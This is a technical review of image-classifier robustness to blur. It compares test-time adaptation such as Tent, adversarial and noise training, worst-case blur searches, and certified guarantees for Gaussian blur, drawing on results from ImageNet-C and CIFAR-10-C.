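Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested Tent under less favourable conditions. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Swin-T is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a small version of ConvNeXt.

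| Test images | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| Tent, one corruption, shuffled batches of 64 | 37.8 | 50.6 | 54.3 |
| Tent, one corruption, one image at a time | 11.4 | 25.6 | 35.6 |
| Tent, one corruption, batches of 64 sorted by class | 10.4 | 7.6 | 30.5 |
| Tent, mixed corruptions, shuffled batches of 64 | 6.5 | 36.9 | 47.4 |
| DDA | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 |

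Under the usual conditions, Tent beats DDA by about 8 to 11 points. When images arrive one at a time or sorted by class, Tent does worse than no adaptation on all three networks, while DDA is unaffected because it handles each image separately. But the version of Tent tested updated all layers except the last and included an extra term to keep predictions varied. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues had found that updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted network, so the original Tent might fail less badly.

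A batch of one image gives a poor estimate of μ and σ. Entropy minimisation can also fail on a single image, because the network can reduce the entropy of its prediction to zero by putting all the probability on the class it already ranks first, even if that class is wrong.

**Mixed corruptions.** Re-estimation relies on the images in a batch having shifted in the same way. Suppose half the batch is blurred, which lowers the edge filter's variance from its training value of 100 to 4, and half is noisy, which raises it to 196. The average is still 100, so re-estimation changes nothing. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, adaptation only reduced the error from 61.1% to 60.9%.

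**Class imbalance.** If a batch contains only cats, a filter that detects fur responds strongly to every image. Normalisation subtracts that shared response, just as it would subtract a shift caused by the camera, so the network loses evidence that the pictures show cats. A camera at a fixed location could easily produce such batches.

Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, and some convolutional networks use group normalisation. Both compute their statistics within each image, so there are no stored training values to replace, but Tent can still adjust the scales and shifts. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4, compared with 76.7 for the standard network without adaptation and 62.2 with adaptation. On the shuffled corruptions, the network with group normalisation had the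 lower error, at 57.3%.

Very large training sets can also remove the benefit. Re-estimation lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7, but made almost no difference to one pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 and 51.6) and made a larger version of the pretrained network slightly worse. Many of the Instagram images were probably blurred, so training on them may have left little for adaptation to correct.

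### How current methods hold up

Newer methods try to make entropy minimisation more stable. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes, EATA learns only from images with low entropy, and SAR looks for settings at which small changes to the model barely affect the entropy. Researchers now commonly test such methods with single images, mixed corruptions or changing class frequencies, which *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls wild conditions.

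Small batches can still cause complete failure. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports ImageNet-C results for batches of two, in which Tent and two more recent methods, CMF and DeYO, had errors between 96% and 99%, close to random guessing. EATA and SAR stayed at about 76%. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports an improvement of 8.3% for single images and 3.0% for mixed corruptions at severity 5. Those comparisons come from the method's developers, and the averages include all corruptions, so they are weak evidence about blur.

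Models trained on images and captions have similar problems. *Ramen* (2026) finds that most existing methods become noticeably less accurate when test images come from several distributions at once, even with the learning rate tuned separately for mixed and unmixed images. Someone deploying a model may not know which kind it will receive. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports that methods that adjust only the normalisation layers give the most consistent results for CLIP on ImageNet-C.

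The method in *Sparse MLLM Anchors, Dense Adaptation* (2026) adjusts a classifier's normalisation layers with guidance from CLIP and a multimodal language model, so that the classifier doesn't learn only from its own predictions. But these outside models may have been trained on blurred images, in which case some of the robustness would still come from exposure to blur.

Most of these evaluations let the method finish adapting before the next batch arrives, but Sreeram and colleagues added time limits. CMF, which won most often on ImageNet-C without time limits, lost 211 of 240 timed comparisons. If images arrive at a fixed rate and a method can process only half of them, it must be twice as accurate on those images as the unadapted network to match its overall accuracy. This is conceivable for a ResNet-50 at the highest severity, where accuracy starts at about 18%, but impossible under mild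 blur, where the unadapted network already labels more than half of the images correctly.

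## What adversarial training does to accuracy on blurred images

Adversarial training changes each training image very slightly, in whatever way most raises the network's loss, and trains the network on the result. It does not use blurred images, so if it improves accuracy on them, exposure to blur is unlikely to be the reason. This makes it a useful test of whether a network can generalise to blur it was not trained on.

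### The training objective

Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for a training image with label y, and δ for a perturbation, a pattern added to the image. Ordinary training chooses θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) set out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, solves

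min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation within the radius ε that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The size ‖δ‖ is usually either the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image.

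Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. For the ℓ2 norm, one step is

new δ = P(δ + α · g / ‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size, and P scales the result back to length ε if it has become longer. (P also keeps every value of the perturbed image between black and white.)

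For example, if an image has just two values, δ starts at (0, 0) and the gradient is (3, 4), then the normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A step of size 0.15 leads to (0.09, 0.12). This has length 0.15, so if the radius is 0.1, P shrinks it to (0.06, 0.08). Many methods repeat the step ten times or more, but Kireev and colleagues mostly used a single step of length ε, which makes training take about twice as much computation as usual.

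### Blur is far outside the training radius

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), which Kireev and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 radius of 0.1 worked best for them. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each number by about half a grey level on a 0–255 scale. The table shows the average ℓ2 distance between the clean images and the blurred ones in CIFAR-10-C.

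| Blur | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 0.43 | 1.61 | 2.98 |
| Motion | 2.40 | 4.33 | 4.97 |
| Zoom | 3.04 | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Glass | 4.70 | 4.27 | 6.28 |

Even the mildest defocus blur changes an image by four times the perturbation radius used in adversarial training, and the strongest glass blur changes it by more than sixty times that radius. Robustness to adversarial perturbations doesn't extend much beyond the radius, so there is no obvious reason to expect adversarial training to help with changes this large.

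### From noise to adversarial perturbations

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under random noise and errors under tiny adversarial perturbations come from the same source. This is a reason to expect some benefit from adversarial training.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. Suppose a clean image lies at distance d from the boundary, and someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when this number exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for d gives

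d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If a classifier has a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A typical noise vector has length about σ√n for an image with n values, or 5.5 on CIFAR-10. A classifier that handles 99% of random perturbations of this length therefore still has an error more than 20 times closer to the original image. Small adversarial perturbations exist because, with so many dimensions, random noise hardly ever points straight at the decision boundary.

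Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicts the distance to the nearest error fairly well for several of them. For one ImageNet photograph, a network mislabelled 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246, and projected gradient descent found one at 0.189.

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that requires no assumption about the classifier. If a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. So no classifier can have both a high error rate under noise and large error-free distances around noisy images. The theorem concerns distances from noisy images, though, and the relationship can fail for clean ones. They report one such case,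 a network for handwritten digits that became more robust to small perturbations but no better under noise.

### The missing step between noise and blur

Ford and colleagues expect classifiers with greater adversarial robustness to also perform better under realistic corruptions in general. However, their mathematics covers only Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Blur moves each image in a single direction, (blurred x − x), and neither the formula nor the theorem limits how many errors lie in that direction.

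The linear classifier shows why this matters. If an image moves a distance L, the classifier errs when

L · c > d,

where c is the cosine of the angle between the movement and the shortest path to the boundary. With d = 0.23 and L = 2.98, the average distance for the strongest defocus, an error requires c to be above 0.078. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 100,000 is aligned that well. If blur acted like a random direction, it would be almost harmless to this classifier. But blur removes fine detail, and a classifier that uses fine detail has a boundary facing that way, so c could be much larger.

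Adversarial training could improve accuracy on blurred images by increasing d, as the noise argument suggests, or by making the network rely less on fine detail, which would reduce c for blur. Relying less on fine detail would also increase c for corruptions that alter coarse shapes and shading, such as fog. Experiments are needed to determine whether accuracy on blur rises.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

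*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks that other researchers had developed. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
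| Defocus | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Glass | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Motion | 38.7 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 30.9 |
| Zoom | 36.2 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Seven of the eight blur results are worse after adversarial training, and accuracy under fog falls almost to zero. Rusak and colleagues conclude that robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply robustness to common corruptions. The ResNet-152 comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the adversarially trained version also had extra layers for removing noise.

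Part of the loss comes from lower accuracy in general. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.5% on clean images, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. Under motion blur, it kept 50% of its clean accuracy, about the same as the ordinary network (51%). It kept much more than the ordinary network under glass blur (51% against 36%), but clearly less under defocus blur (35% against 51%).

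Kireev and colleagues object that earlier studies used a training radius suited to resisting attacks and never adjusted it for corruptions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with various ℓ∞ radii. At the customary radius of 8/255, average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% from ordinary training. At 1/255, it was 82.7%. Training with the larger radius makes the network ignore so much of the image that its accuracy falls on all images, which cancels the gain on corrupted ones.

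This explains much of the conflict on CIFAR-10 but not on larger images. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial training at the best ℓ2 radius raised average accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%, and at the best ℓ∞ radius only to 47.7%. The gains were probably not limited by a narrow search, because Kireev and colleagues widened the range of radii until the best one was no longer at its edge. The ℓ2 gain came from the severe corruptions. Training raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.9% at severity 5 but lowered it from 70.9% to 70.1% at severity 1.

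The two studies are therefore compatible. The networks that Rusak and colleagues tested were worse on most corruptions, but tuning the radius can prevent this. Tuning produced a large gain only on CIFAR-10's tiny images.

### How the best radius depends on the blur

The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10-C changes with the ℓ2 radius, in per cent. A radius of zero means ordinary training.

| Test images | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
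|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 83.8 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Glass | 56.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Motion | 79.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| Zoom | 79.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 improves accuracy on all four blurs. At 0.5, a radius often used in research on adversarial attacks, the gain on defocus blur disappears, but accuracy on glass blur is still 25 points higher than with ordinary training. Accuracy is highest at 0.2 for glass blur (81.6%) and at 0.1 for the other three.

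The brightness row helps explain this. Changing the brightness does little harm to any of these networks, so accuracy in that row shows roughly how well each one classifies images in general. The ordinary network's accuracy is about 10 points lower under defocus than under brightness changes, and 37 points lower under glass blur. For the network trained at a radius of 1, the gaps are less than half a point and about 2 points, but it now misclassifies about a fifth of images whether they are blurred or not. Mild defocus leaves little accuracy to recover, so a larger radius soon loses more accuracy on defocused images than it recovers. Glass blur does serious damage even at low severity, so the larger radius remains worthwhile for those images.

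In the comparison by Yin and colleagues described earlier, the adversarially trained network's results look much like the column for 0.5. Its accuracy rose sharply under glass blur and by about 9 points under Gaussian blur, but fell by about a point under defocus blur and barely changed under motion blur. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, 9 points below ordinary training. An average over several blurs would hide the lack of improvement under defocus and motion blur.

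#### Had the network really not met blur?

At a radius of 0.1, the adversarial perturbations used in training are too small to produce even the mildest defocus in CIFAR-10-C, and Kireev and colleagues otherwise only mirrored and cropped the training images. Better accuracy on blurred images is therefore good evidence of generalisation. It is arguably better evidence than the results for AugMix or DeepAugment, whose operations can themselves produce blur.

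Two details weaken this slightly. First, Kireev and colleagues chose the radius that gave the best accuracy on the test corruptions. When they repeated the choice on the benchmark's four spare corruptions, the best ℓ2 radius was the same, but one of the four is Gaussian blur. Blurred images therefore influenced the choice of radius, although choosing from only eight values leaves little room for overfitting. Second, the mildest defocus changes images by an average distance of 0.43, so much of it falls within a radius of 0.5 or more. Training at such a radius partly covers mild defocus, although the most harmful perturbation will seldom look like blur.

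#### Confidence

Adversarial training also made confidence more accurate on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, ℓ2 training reduced this error from 16.6% to 10.5%. On ImageNet-100 the improvement was again small, from 10.0% to 9.4%, and ℓ∞ training increased the error to 12.4%. Calibration error kept falling as the radius grew, even after accuracy had begun to drop. Lower calibration error is limited evidence of a better classifier, since one that spreads its probability evenly over all classes has no calibration error and is useless.

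### Random noise as a cheaper alternative

If adversarial robustness and robustness to noise are related, a developer could train on random noise instead of searching for harmful perturbations. Results for blur differ between studies, and seem to depend heavily on how noisy and clean images are mixed in training.

Noise with standard deviation σ has a length close to σ√n, so the noisy copies of an image lie near the surface of a sphere around it. Training on noise makes the average loss on that surface small but leaves the loss inside the sphere unconstrained. Adversarial training is designed to limit the largest loss anywhere within a chosen radius of the image, including at the image itself.

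Kireev and colleagues trained a network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, then measured its loss at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher on images with less noise. They call this σ-overfitting, because the network has adapted to one strength of noise as well as to noise in general. Leaving half the training images clean reduces the problem, and adversarially trained networks did not show it.

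The table compares the best version of each method on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise on all images | Noise on half | Adversarial (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Defocus | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| Glass | 56.6 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 77.2 |
| Motion | 79.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Zoom | 79.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |

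Adding noise to every training image lowers accuracy on three of the four blurs. When only half the images have noise, accuracy improves on all four, and the results are close to those of adversarial training. Blur smooths away an image's grain, so blurred images are probably especially unlike the training images if those are all grainy.

σ-overfitting may explain some of the earlier reports that noise training harms accuracy under blur, but probably not all of them. Yin and colleagues drew the noise level for each image at random, from zero upwards, and their network still lost almost 4 points under motion blur.

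#### Noise on full-size photographs

On ImageNet, networks trained with noise classified blurred images considerably more accurately than the adversarially trained networks discussed above. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half the images. The noise level that worked best was very strong, at σ = 0.5, or about 128 grey levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C, including for a version trained with noise levels drawn from five weaker settings (σ = 0.08 to 0.38).

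| Blur | Standard | Five weaker noise levels | σ = 0.5 | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 39 | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Glass | 27 | 33 | 38 | 37 |
| Motion | 39 | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Zoom | 36 | 37 | 42 | 40 |

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network with noise (σ = 0.5) added to half the images. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points on every type of blur and fell by only 0.2 points on clean images. Ford and colleagues had earlier gained just 3 points on defocus blur and 1 on zoom blur, using a different architecture that they trained from scratch with noise of varying strength added to every image. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which change mattered most.

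The last column shows a method halfway between random noise and adversarial training. Rusak and colleagues trained a small second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into noise that caused the classifier to make the most errors, while training the classifier to classify the noisy images correctly. The generator had to treat every pixel independently and keep the noise at a fixed overall strength, so it could change the noise distribution but not tailor the noise to a particular image.

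Compared with training on σ = 0.5, this search for the worst noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 58% to 65%, but it gave no further benefit on any of the blurs. Well-chosen random noise had already given all the help that noise could give on blurred images, so the search seems unimportant for blur.

Networks trained on noise also became somewhat harder to attack, which is consistent with Ford and colleagues' argument. Under a very small ℓ∞ attack (ε = 0.001), accuracy was 18.1% for the standard network, 28.1% for the network trained with σ = 0.5 noise, and 58.5% for an adversarially trained network. The two kinds of robustness are only loosely related, since the network that best resists attacks is far from the best on blurred photographs.

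### Measuring distance with a network's own features

Distance in pixel values, as noted earlier, is a poor guide to how different two pictures look. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the outputs of a neural network's layers instead of pixels:

d(x, x′)² = Σ a(l) · ‖φ(l, x) − φ(l, x′)‖²,

where φ(l, x) is the output of layer l for image x and a(l) is that layer's importance.

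Across severity levels, LPIPS correlates better with a standard network's error than the ℓ2 norm does for every group of corruptions except noise. Under LPIPS, the mildest glass blur moves an image about 80 times as far as the mildest defocus blur does, compared with 11 times under the ℓ2 norm.

Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because the distance itself comes from a network. Kireev and colleagues avoid the problem with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). It works as follows:

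- Run the image through the network being trained and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs of several layers, as well as the image itself.
- Add a perturbation to each of these in the direction of its gradient, with a separate radius for each layer.
- Update the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed outputs.

The method is "relaxed" because the perturbed outputs don't have to be ones that a real image could produce. Training with it on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training, 1.3 for ℓ2 adversarial training and 9.4 for an earlier method designed to constrain the true LPIPS distance.

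Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 84.1% with RLAT and 83.4% with ℓ2 adversarial training. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real. Among the four blurs, only glass blur improved much, from 77.2% to 80.4%. Accuracy on the other three changed by at most 0.1 points. On ImageNet-100, average accuracy over all corruptions rose from 48.4% to 48.8%.

RLAT is more useful when added to varied augmentation. AugMix with its consistency loss scored 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images. Adding RLAT raised these scores to 89.6% and 61.1%. AugMix alone improves accuracy much more than any form of adversarial training in this comparison, so a developer choosing just one method would do better with AugMix. These scores are averages over all corruptions, so they don't show how much of the gain from adding RLAT applies to blur.

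### The shift towards low frequencies

Yin and colleagues use spatial frequency to explain why adversarial training improves accuracy on some corruptions and reduces it on others. Their Fourier heat maps show that adversarial training, like noise training, makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad shapes. This should help when a corruption mainly damages fine detail and hurt when it alters coarse shading and contrast.

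One test added noise of a fixed strength, restricted to a chosen range of frequencies, to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained network or the noise-trained one. When the noise contained high frequencies, the ordinary network did far worse than both.

The adversarial perturbations that most harm an ordinary network contain far more fine detail than natural photographs do. After adversarial training, the most harmful perturbations are concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs. Training has apparently removed the errors that were easy to cause at high frequencies, so an attacker has to alter coarse features instead.

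A small radius can produce this shift because fine detail in photographs tends to be faint. In an 8-by-8-pixel patch of a colour image, stripes that vary by 2.5 grey levels either side of their average have an ℓ2 length of about 0.1, so a perturbation of that size can erase them. Stripes that vary by 50 levels have a length of 1.9, and a perturbation of the same size weakens them by only 5%. A network trained against such perturbations can't depend on faint patterns, but it can still use strong ones. Blur also removes faint, fine patterns, so the network has already learned to classify images without some of what blur removes.

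#### Why glass blur gains so much more than defocus

Frequency alone doesn't explain the differences between blurs. Defocus and glass blur both damage fine detail, yet adversarial training on ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under glass blur by 4 points and lowered it under defocus blur by 17. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, noise training also helped more under glass blur, raising accuracy by 10 points, compared with 3 under defocus blur and none under zoom blur.

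This may be because glass blur scatters pixels, which adds false fine detail, such as ragged edges, as well as destroying real detail. Noise and adversarial perturbations also add false detail, so a network that learns to ignore them should be able to ignore ragged edges too. Defocus blur adds no false detail to ignore, and strong defocus may also remove the medium-sized patterns that an adversarially trained network relies on.

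None of these studies tested this explanation directly. If it is right, average blur scores that include glass blur overstate accuracy on images from badly focused cameras. A direct test would compare glass blur with an ordinary blur that removes the same frequencies without scattering pixels.

#### The cost under fog and low contrast

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images in nearly every experiment. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under fog falls from 88.5% to 77.5% at the perturbation radius that is best overall, and to 54.1% at a radius of 1. Even the smallest radius that Kireev and colleagues tried, 0.01, lowers it by almost 2 points. A camera on a car has to deal with fog as well as motion blur, so the loss on fog could easily outweigh the gain on blur.

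Results from a method called AdvProp suggest that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy under fog. AdvProp trains on both clean and adversarial images but gives each kind its own batch-normalisation layers, and uses only the layers for clean images at deployment. In Kireev and colleagues' comparison, it scored 88.2% under fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and kept most of the gains on blur, with 87.1% under defocus, 82.2% under motion, 85.8% under zoom and 74.4% under glass blur. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.7%, only 0.4 points below ordinary training. Under low contrast, however, accuracy still fell from 76.4% to 68.6%.

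For blur, AdvProp therefore looks like a better compromise than plain adversarial training, although plain ℓ2 training has a slightly higher average accuracy over all corruptions (83.4% against 82.9%). The result also suggests that part of the loss under fog comes from how the network normalises its filter outputs, not only from the features it has learned.

### Newer and larger models

The experiments described so far used convolutional networks from 2021 or earlier. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) is more recent but also small in scale. It proposes a form of adversarial training that arranges the network's features around a typical example, or prototype, of each class. Averaged over 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10, this method's accuracy was 0.57 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, the second-best method.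 All the networks compared were adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show whether either method beats ordinary training on blurred images.

In 2026, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, a vision transformer, but they used ordinary blur and noise, so their results don't show whether adversarial training helps a model of that size.

Most of the benefit disappeared between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, which is a reason for caution about larger models. Large models pretrained on web images also start with higher accuracy under blur, so adversarial training has less to improve and could still reduce clean accuracy by the same amount. A fair test would tune the perturbation radius for the large model and report accuracy on each type of blur separately. It should also include a version trained with noise on half the images, because that method takes less compute, matched adversarial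 training on CIFAR-10 blur, and did better on ImageNet.

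## Worst-case blur, guarantees, and adversarial robustness on blurred images

Blur and adversarial perturbations can also occur in the same image. A developer may blur incoming images to suppress a perturbation, or an attacker may use blur itself as the perturbation. An attacker may also perturb a photograph that a badly focused lens has already blurred.

### Blurring images as a defence

Yin and colleagues explain why removing high frequencies from images doesn't make a classifier robust to adversarial perturbations. Several proposed defences assumed that these perturbations consist only of fine detail, so that blurring every image before classifying it would remove them. The defences often used JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail, and Yin and colleagues call them unsuccessful.

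The perturbations that fooled an ordinary network covered all frequencies about evenly. They contained more fine detail than photographs do mainly because photographs have so little.

A low-pass filter therefore lets a good part of such a perturbation through. The filter from the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments keeps 22% of the frequencies, so a perturbation spread evenly across all frequencies keeps 22% of its squared length, or 47% of its length, even if the attacker knew nothing about the filter.

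An attacker who knows about the blur can compute the gradient through the filter. With a Gaussian blur of σ = 2, making the broad stripes from the earlier worked example 22% stronger cancels the effect of the blur, but the fine stripes would have to be about 140 times stronger, so the attack shifts to broad patterns.

This works only if the network makes errors on broad patterns. The Fourier heat maps described earlier suggest that it does, since an ordinary network's error is low only for the very lowest frequencies. Those maps use stripes with a random sign, and a deliberate search should find errors more easily. But the stripes are many times larger than the usual adversarial budget, so the maps don't prove that *small* low-frequency perturbations would succeed. The earlier finding that successful attacks on the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency is better evidence.

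On ImageNet, an attacker may not need a search. Yin and colleagues found that certain single stripe patterns cut accuracy below 10% while leaving the object recognisable. These patterns change a typical pixel by about 27 grey levels.

The filter lowered accuracy not only on clean and foggy images but also on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, from 82.3% to 69.2%. The earlier results showed that blurring the input can be a reasonable way to prepare a network for blurred photographs, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who can adapt to it.

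### Searching for the most harmful blur

An attacker who uses blur as the perturbation controls only a few numbers, such as the width of a Gaussian or the length and angle of a motion blur. With θ for these parameters and Θ for their allowed range, the attacker looks for

max over θ in Θ of loss(blur(x, θ), y).

The simplest method tries random values of the blur parameters θ and keeps the most harmful. A gradient search starts from a random θ and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the loss. This is projected gradient descent on θ instead of the pixels. The resulting image can differ from the original by far more than an ordinary adversarial budget allows, but the change always looks like blur.

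Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, tried both methods on an ordinary ImageNet network, allowing any Gaussian blur up to σ = 6 on 224-pixel images. The network's accuracy fell from 74.4% on the original images to 9.6% with the worst of 10 random blurs for each image, 8.4% with the worst of 100, and 8.2% with the gradient search.

The search method hardly matters here because Gaussian blur has one parameter and stronger blur is usually more harmful, so a few random draws are enough to find a blur near the maximum strength. The same network scored 11.2% on ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian blur, which is the same for every image. Choosing the blur separately for each image therefore seems to add little, although the two tests may not use exactly the same maximum strength.

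Average accuracy over the whole range would be much higher, because it would include mild blurs. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be even larger for blurs with a direction. Suppose an attacker can choose among 20 directions of motion blur, and the network misclassifies every image in one direction but none in the other 19. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Worst-case tests are therefore likely to be more informative for motion blur and lens errors than for Gaussian blur.

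A search can only find errors. If it finds none, a harmful blur may still exist between the values it tried.

### A guarantee for Gaussian blur

For Gaussian blur, it is possible to prove that no harmful blur exists up to a certain strength. The proof uses the fact that successive Gaussian blurs add their variances. Blurring with variance α multiplies frequency f by exp(−2π²αf²), so blurring again with variance β gives

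exp(−2π²αf²) · exp(−2π²βf²) = exp(−2π²(α + β)f²).

Blurring with σ = 3 and then σ = 4, for example, is the same as blurring once with σ = 5.

The guarantee applies to a *smoothed* classifier, which takes a vote over many blurred copies of an image. It makes each copy by drawing a variance V at random from an exponential distribution with rate λ (density λ · exp(−λv), mean 1/λ) and blurring the image by that amount. An ordinary network classifies each copy, and the class with the most votes wins. pA is the winner's share of the votes, and pB is the runner-up's.

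If an attacker blurs the image with variance α before the vote, the copies have variance α + V. Because V is exponentially distributed, α + V has the same distribution as V restricted to values above α. The attacker's blur therefore has the same effect as deleting every vote from variances below α and rescaling the rest.

The deleted share is 1 − exp(−λα), and the remaining votes grow by a factor of exp(λα) so that they again add up to one. In the worst case, all the deleted votes were for the winner. The new shares then satisfy

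winner ≥ exp(λα) · [pA − (1 − exp(−λα))] = 1 − exp(λα) · (1 − pA),

runner-up ≤ exp(λα) · pB.

The winner is certain to stay ahead if the first bound is larger than the second, which rearranges to

α < −(1/λ) · ln(1 − pA + pB).

With pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and a mean variance of 4, the limit is a variance of 4 · ln 5 = 6.4, or a σ of about 2.5 pixels. At σ = 2, the top class still has at least 73% of the votes. No added Gaussian blur below the limit can change the predicted class, even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

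Li, Rimanic and colleagues derive the same bound from a more general theorem about image transformations. They also tried drawing the variance from a uniform distribution and from half of a bell curve, but the exponential distribution certified the strongest blur on average when the distributions had the same spread.

#### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which the bound covers every blur up to a chosen strength. The table gives results for 500 test images from each dataset. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

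| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest σ allowed, in pixels | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Ordinary network, no added blur | 98.6 | 88.6 | 74.4 |
| Ordinary network, worst blur found | 12.2 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Smoothed, no added blur | 96.8 | 76.2 | 59.2 |
| Smoothed, worst blur found | 91.2 | 65.8 | 52.6 |
| Smoothed, certified | 90.6 | 63.6 | 51.6 |

True worst-case accuracy lies between the last two rows. These rows differ by at most about 2 points, so the bound is close to the best possible for these classifiers.

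The guarantee lowers accuracy on unblurred ImageNet photographs by about 15 points. With a mean variance of 10, as in the ImageNet experiment, certifying σ = 6 also requires the winning class to get more than 98.6% of the votes, if the runner-up gets all the others.

With a mean of 5, the winner needs over 99.96% of the votes, and certified accuracy was zero. With a mean of 20, it needs only about 92%, but the copies are so blurred that accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 53.2% and certified accuracy to 48.4%.

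The vote shares are estimates. Li, Rimanic and colleagues used 100,000 blurred copies of each image to calculate a lower limit for pA, with a 0.1% chance of error. Classifying that many copies is practical for checking a test set but far too slow for a camera that has to classify images continuously.

#### Does it extend to other blurs?

The certified networks were trained on randomly transformed images, which for this certificate included Gaussian-blurred ones. The certificate is therefore a strong guarantee for blur that training covered, but is not by itself evidence of generalisation to new kinds of blur.

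Li, Rimanic and colleagues tested other kinds of corruption separately. They used a network trained for a combination of Gaussian blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, and tested it on common corruptions at severity 5. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Blur | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, TSS | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, AugMix | ImageNet, TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 34.6 | 75.8 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 33.0 |
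| Defocus | 49.0 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 22.6 | 25.6 |
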